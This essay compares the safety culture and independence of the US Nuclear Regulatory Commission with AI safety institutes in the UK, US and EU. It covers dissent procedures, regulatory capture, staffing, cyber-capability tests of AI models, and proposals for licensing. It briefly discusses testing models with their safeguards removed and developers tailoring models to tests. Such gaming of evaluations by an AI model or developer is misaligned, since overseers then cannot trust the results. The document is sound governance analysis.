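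Lutz and Cole's report makes a version of this case. They work for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that wants faster deployment of new reactors. In June 2025 it held a closed workshop with former NRC officials and interviewed others who couldn't attend. Participants complained that detailed guidance had crowded out engineering judgement and led to steadily rising demands on licensees. One said the agency "went too far and now there is rigidity". Another described a technical reviewer who had misunderstood the overall safety design of a system and escalated a non-issue through two levels of management.

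The participants wanted to keep the NRC's dissent procedures. A former branch chief said many significant concerns might otherwise have gone unaddressed. But the participants also said cases sometimes dragged on for years and took people away from more important work. Historically, the agency had given every differing professional opinion the same weight, whatever the risk. Some dissenters only wanted the NRC to record their view, not to overturn a decision, which suggests that a shorter procedure would have satisfied them.

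This testimony is useful, but it comes mostly from the top of the organisation. The participants' past jobs included five as commissioner, four as executive director for operations and only one as engineer. The 2020 survey showed how differently lower-ranking staff see the agency. A manager who remembers a dissent as a waste of time may be right, but may also have been the subject of the complaint.

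The report also describes delays that a regulator could fix without becoming less cautious about safety. The commissioners almost never met their own voting deadlines, legal advice came late, and senior managers changed jobs so often that they sometimes couldn't recognise an easy question. Hiring took an average of 148 days in 2023, compared with a government target of 80.

Nobody in this debate has shown how much of the delay was unnecessary. Researchers could find out by sampling completed licence reviews and counting how many of the regulator's questions led to a design change or revealed an error. If very few did, the reformers would have a much stronger case, though some caution would still be worthwhile because one question in a thousand might prevent a serious accident.

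A regulator that spends months on trivial issues also falls short of the standard definition of safety culture, which requires giving each issue the attention its significance warrants. The reformers' complaint is therefore partly an argument for a better safety culture. But it is hard to know beforehand which issues are trivial.

### The case that the NRC is losing its independence

Critics worry more about who makes the decisions than about efficiency. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reported that three current officials, speaking anonymously, said the agency now makes major decisions only with the consent of the Department of Energy or the White House. Congress created the NRC in 1975 to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, but officials from the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, now sit on a steering body for the NRC's reforms.

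The White House also reviews significant NRC rules before the public sees them, and the president settles any disagreement between the two. In June 2025 the president dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner who had criticised cuts to the federal workforce. Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the commission, told Camacho that politicians and industry were influencing the regulator in ways that affect public safety.

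The administration replies that regulation has stifled nuclear power for decades and that the new leaders recognise its potential. In *'Independence does not mean isolation'* (Acharya, 2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says that the agency agrees with the administration about faster licensing but isn't compromising safety. An agency can share a goal with the government and still judge each reactor honestly. Whether the NRC does so will be clearest from how it responds when its technical staff object to a project that the government wants.

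Political control doesn't always make regulation faster, either. A rule to regulate fusion separately from fission was ready for publication in May 2025, but it went into White House review in July and was still there when Camacho wrote about it the following February. Reformers share some of the critics' worries. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance considers reform essential, but says public trust in the NRC rests on its independence, transparency and expert staff.

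The NRC is losing expert staff. *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026. For comparison, the 2020 survey went to 2,802 people. Most of the losses were voluntary retirements, and the period began ten months before the executive order, so the order can't be the only cause. The ADVANCE Act had given the NRC new powers to hire directly, pay more and award bonuses, but in two years the NRC had used them only to give 18 people performance bonuses totalling $335,000.

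Losing experts could make the NRC more lenient, because fewer people would notice a problem. It could also make the agency more rigid. Lutz and Cole's participants said that staff without deep knowledge of a subject fall back on detailed guidance, which the reformers dislike. Both sides therefore have reason to want the NRC to keep its specialists.

### Dissent over the reforms

Some of the changes already affect oversight of existing plants. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) approved a leaner inspection programme, citing the industry's sustained performance, new technology and instructions from Congress and the president. In July it proposed to drop the rule that radiation doses must be as low as reasonably achievable and use fixed thresholds instead. The NRC's commissioners have also ordered a study of how the changes together affect oversight. It is planned to finish in December 2028, when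 the new rules may have been in force for about two years.

On 18 September 2026, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, senior Democrats on the committees that fund the NRC, wrote to Nieh. In their letter (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), they counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. They asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion on the reforms, management's response to each, and the results that would lead the NRC to restore a requirement it had removed. They gave the agency 15 days to reply.

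Those records would be better evidence about the NRC's culture than another general survey, because they would show how managers answered specific technical objections. The number of objections would be harder to interpret. A low number might mean that staff support the reforms, or that the likely dissenters have retired or no longer think the form is worth filling in.

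## Which lessons carry over to AI safety institutes and AI regulators?

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test and study advanced AI systems but usually can't license or penalise the companies that build them. Researchers have often looked to nuclear power for lessons about AI, but seldom for lessons about a regulator's own safety culture. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear power. Those on domestic regulation study the structure and powers of agencies like the NRC and the FAA, and several recommend a single oversight body with a clear mandate. Hatz says in one sentence that both AI developers and regulatory bodies need a strong safety culture. The details that follow, such as deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable, are about managing AI risks and don't cover how an overseer's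 own staff should behave.

Applying the nuclear guidance to AI overseers is therefore mostly inference. But it fits institutes without legal powers better than one might expect, because the NEA applies its attributes to the technical support organisations that advise a regulator as well as to the regulator itself. An institute that tests models and reports to the government does similar work to these organisations.

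### Three AI bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI so that they can keep the public safe. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and AI companies let it test leading models before release. In describing itself, the institute mentions no power to license, fine or stop a developer.

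The American body, CAISSI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Until 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name reflects a presidential order to call AI "super intelligence" (Dinner, 2026, *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks from AI, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons.

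The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation takes direction from the Commerce Secretary. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that these cover testing before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testers can then see what a model could do for someone who bypassed its refusals.

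Of the three, only the EU's AI Office is a regulator. It is part of the European Commission and implements the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines. Kore and Dhawan point out in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that the Office has its own AI safety unit, which links technical evaluation directly to enforcement.

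### Does safety come first?

The NEA wants leaders to put safety first when it conflicts with a schedule or a budget. On its recruitment page, the AI Security Institute mentions AI's potential to boost economic growth, creativity and education alongside its "significant risks", without ranking them. The lack of a ranking matters less than it would at a regulator, because the institute doesn't decide whether to delay a product. But it does decide how long to test a model and how bluntly to report the results, and staff making those choices would benefit from knowing which aim comes first.

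The government has also narrowed the institute's remit. In February 2025 it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and, as Kore and Dhawan describe, excluded bias and freedom of speech from its work. Critics said this would leave many harms to society unaddressed. A narrower remit may help a small body concentrate, but its inspectors have nowhere to report problems that fall outside that remit.

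The American centre has a more serious conflict. As well as testing American models, it is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help the US dominate international standards. Similarly, before Fukushima, the same Japanese bureaucracy regulated and promoted nuclear power. The comparison is imperfect because the centre doesn't regulate anyone. But if it found that an American model was dangerous, foreign governments could use the finding to justify the kind of regulation the centre is supposed to oppose. Writing down that trade aims must not influence technical findings would take little effort and would at least give staff a rule to cite.

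### Room to disagree

NRC staff can attach a written objection to a draft and receive a reasoned answer. The UK and US AI bodies don't mention an equivalent in their public descriptions, though they may have one internally.

Testers may disagree about whether a model's failure in a test shows that it lacks an ability. In a cyber test that the UK institute published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into a simulated network. The institute noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, different prompts or more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Suppose that in a future test the team wants to report that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but one tester thinks they stopped too early. Under a procedure like the NRC's, she would attach a page to the draft explaining why. A senior colleague would have to reply, and the person signing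 the report would see both the objection and the reply.

The procedure would have to be quick. If a developer plans to release a model next week, even the NRC's new target of 11 to 15 business days is too slow. An institute could promise a short answer before release and a fuller one later. Since the institute can't block the release, it should probably send any serious disagreement to the developer and the responsible minister.

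### Experts from the industry

An overseer can't question a developer's claims without enough people who understand them. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine industry cases, including aircraft certification, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies were more heavily involved where the risks were severe or uncertain, the information was sensitive and a few firms dominated the market.

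Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. They estimate that this would take hundreds of auditing staff in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU, with up to a dozen people investigating a single threat. They scaled staffing in other industries to an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024 to get this figure, which they call a rough first estimate. They didn't measure which auditing regimes work well.

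The UK institute's workload depends on how many important models there are, wherever their developers are based, so being in a medium-sized country doesn't reduce it much. The institute may therefore have too few staff, even if it seems to have enough for a country of that size by this standard.

Many of the people who can do this work come from the companies they would be testing. The institute's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Such people know where to look for problems, but they may also share assumptions with their former colleagues, as Japan's regulators did with the nuclear industry. Kore and Dhawan report that institutes struggle to compete with industry pay, and that some have explored university posts, fellowships and research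 sabbaticals from industry. Sabbaticals make recruitment easier, but the testers then return to companies whose models they may have tested.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors of AI companies disclose their financial ties, and that people moving between industry and auditing, in either direction, observe a cooling-off period. The same rules would make sense for public institutes, although a long wait before joining could exclude most of the qualified candidates. Institutes would lose fewer of them by making recruits sell their shares and keeping them from working on their former employer's models for a year or so.

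### Who answers for a model that has passed?

In nuclear power, the regulator's approval doesn't relieve the operator of its prime responsibility for safety. The UK institute takes a similar position on its own tests, stating that evaluations cannot currently act as a "certification" that a system is safe (quoted in Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). In the December test, OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra its own highest cyber risk rating, "Critical". The institute's results supported the rating, and OpenAI chose the safeguards for the public version.

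The institute's side of the arrangement is reasonably sound, but the developer's side is weaker, at least where no law requires the developer to prove anything. A nuclear licensee must satisfy the regulator before it can run a plant. Hatz describes a proposal called "affirmative safety" that would apply this idea to AI by requiring developers to demonstrate that certain risks stay below thresholds fixed in advance. Without such a duty, a company could rely on the government's tests in place of some of its own, or use them to reassure customers.

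A good result may also be less reassuring than it looks. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. This is true if the testers tried hard enough, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that it can be difficult to know whether they did.

An overseer can also rely too heavily on the company it oversees, as the FAA did when it delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. An understaffed AI safety institute might accept a developer's own test results without repeating the important tests.

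### Who reviews the institute?

Nuclear regulators are supposed to assess their own culture periodically and invite peer reviews. According to Kore and Dhawan, the international network of AI safety institutes was developing shared measures of effectiveness in 2025, and there was talk of external reviews. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the American centre asked for public comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. Such comments can improve a test, but they won't reveal whether staff hesitate to report bad news about a company that gives them access.

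A full IAEA-style assessment would be too slow, since the Swiss regulator's took three years, about as long as the UK institute has existed. A smaller version might consist of confidential interviews after each major test, with someone from another country's institute reading the notes. The interviewers could look for beliefs such as "the company would tell us if it had found something worse" or "last month's model was harmless, so this one probably is". These examples are invented, but people easily form such beliefs when they usually turn out to be right.

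### Publishing mistakes

The UK institute has shown that it can admit an error. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every completed run without human help. Unlike an earlier network, Zero Energy had no weak route planted by the testers. The institute released a full paper the same day and said it had tested the models with their cyber safeguards off.

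It also disclosed a mistake in the setup. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They still had no login details, but in effect they began as an attacker with a foothold in the network. The test is therefore weaker evidence of whether they could have broken in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

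The institute deserves credit for this disclosure, which weakened a dramatic result. But the error had made the models look more dangerous, which is easier to admit than an error that made them look safer. If the institute discovered after a model's release that a mistake had hidden a dangerous ability, admitting it would embarrass the institute and possibly the developer. The institute could prepare for this by promising to publish corrections and not to punish staff who report their own errors, as the NEA recommends for regulators.

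Full openness isn't possible. Kore and Dhawan note that the UK institute keeps some details of its methods secret so that developers can't tailor their models to the tests. A more troubling limit is that developers can influence what outsiders publish. Brundage and colleagues say that companies usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that these companies can substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Institutes could at least publish the terms on who may delay or edit a report.

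### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

AI has no agreed measure of adequate safety. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science, in which rewording a prompt can change a model's score significantly and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Institute staff therefore have to rely on judgement even more than nuclear inspectors do, so their shared habits matter more. But a bad culture is also harder to recognise, because two careful people may disagree completely about how much attention a new AI capability deserves. There is therefore more reason to examine an overseer's culture in AI than in nuclear power, although the nuclear methods for doing so are less reliable there.

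AI also changes much faster. The UK institute spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy simulation and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but a model solved it the first time the institute used it. No model had completed The Last Ones, an easier simulation with a planted route, until April. This speed weakens the case for slow assessments and strengthens the case for continuous learning, since what staff learnt from last year's models may no longer be true. The institute says it has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year, so it seems to be checking them against the results.

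An institute founded in 2023 has had little time to develop basic assumptions, so its leaders can probably change a bad habit more easily than the leaders of a fifty-year-old agency could.

Having only a few leading developers helps with testing, because a public body can get to know each of them well, but it makes independence harder to maintain. An institute that falls out with one company could lose access to a large share of the systems it was set up to study, and staff who want to work on the most advanced models have only a few companies they could move to. Many nuclear regulators also oversee just a few licensees, so the warnings about capture apply to AI too, probably more strongly.

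The most important difference is that the UK and US bodies get access by consent, and an AI company can decline to renew an agreement. A nuclear regulator can demand documents and keep a plant shut. Politics can also change the terms. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the centre renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the government's AI Action Plan. According to MeriTalk, the partners were OpenAI and Anthropic.

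Because AI safety institutes depend on developers' consent, their staff always have a reason to avoid offending developers. That makes recorded dissent and honest publication more valuable, but the same dependence limits what these practices can achieve. An institute with the moral courage to publish a damning report might never see the company's next model. Because it can't refuse a licence or order costly work, an institute also has less influence over a developer's culture than the NEA attributes to a nuclear regulator. As in Japan, it would make sense to fix the institute's structure before its culture.

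### Should institutes become regulators?

One way to do this is to give the institutes legal powers. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning them into independent national regulators with three kinds of licence:

- a training licence for developers who use more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of the total computation, to train a model
- a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 such operations a second
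- an application licence for products built on licensed models, with automatic approval if they add no significant capability

The regulator would also enforce several bans, including bans on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI that develops other AI. It could revoke licences, delete systems and pursue criminal cases. Scholefield and colleagues want a similar international arrangement, with a treaty that would let a network of institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

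With legal powers, institutes would no longer depend on consent, and developers would have to respond to what the tests found. Legal powers would also address a complaint, reported by Kore and Dhawan, that governments may use institutes to delay or replace stricter regulation. An institute that only publishes reports can make a country look well protected even though nobody has to act on them.

There are good reasons to keep evaluation separate from enforcement, though. Kore and Dhawan argue that institutes can work closely with developers because they concentrate on science, and that institutes can change their methods quickly, whereas regulation needs consistent standards that companies can rely on. An engineer may discuss an odd result openly with a visiting researcher, but consult a lawyer first if the researcher can revoke the company's licence.

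The tests may not be ready for that role either. A regulator would struggle to defend refusing a licence if a slightly different prompt might have reversed the result. Fixed thresholds quickly become outdated because better algorithms need less computation to reach the same ability. Scholefield and colleagues cite Heim and Koessler's suggestion that governments revise them as often as every couple of months. A licensing body could also become too cautious, as critics say the NRC has.

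Brundage and colleagues would rather not rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility. They propose private auditors overseen by an "auditor of auditors", which could revoke their accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. Stein and colleagues also see a role for private firms, mainly in checking companies' governance and security, but they want public bodies to oversee those firms and run the most sensitive model tests themselves.

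It might be best for an institute to remain an evaluator while a separate regulator has the power to demand access and act on the results. This is roughly how a technical support organisation works with a nuclear regulator. The institute could keep its informal contacts with engineers, and a company couldn't end the testing because it disliked a report. Some companies would still be guarded with the institute because its findings would go to the regulator, but less so than with an official who could penalise them directly.

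Neither arrangement determines what happens when experts and decision-makers disagree. ControlAI's plan includes a Scientific Advisory Group and an AI Safety Board that could order a shutdown. The plan doesn't say what the Board must do if it wants to license a model that the advisers think is dangerous. Legal powers alone wouldn't settle this, as the FAA showed, but ControlAI could easily add the NEA's rule that leaders must explain such decisions.
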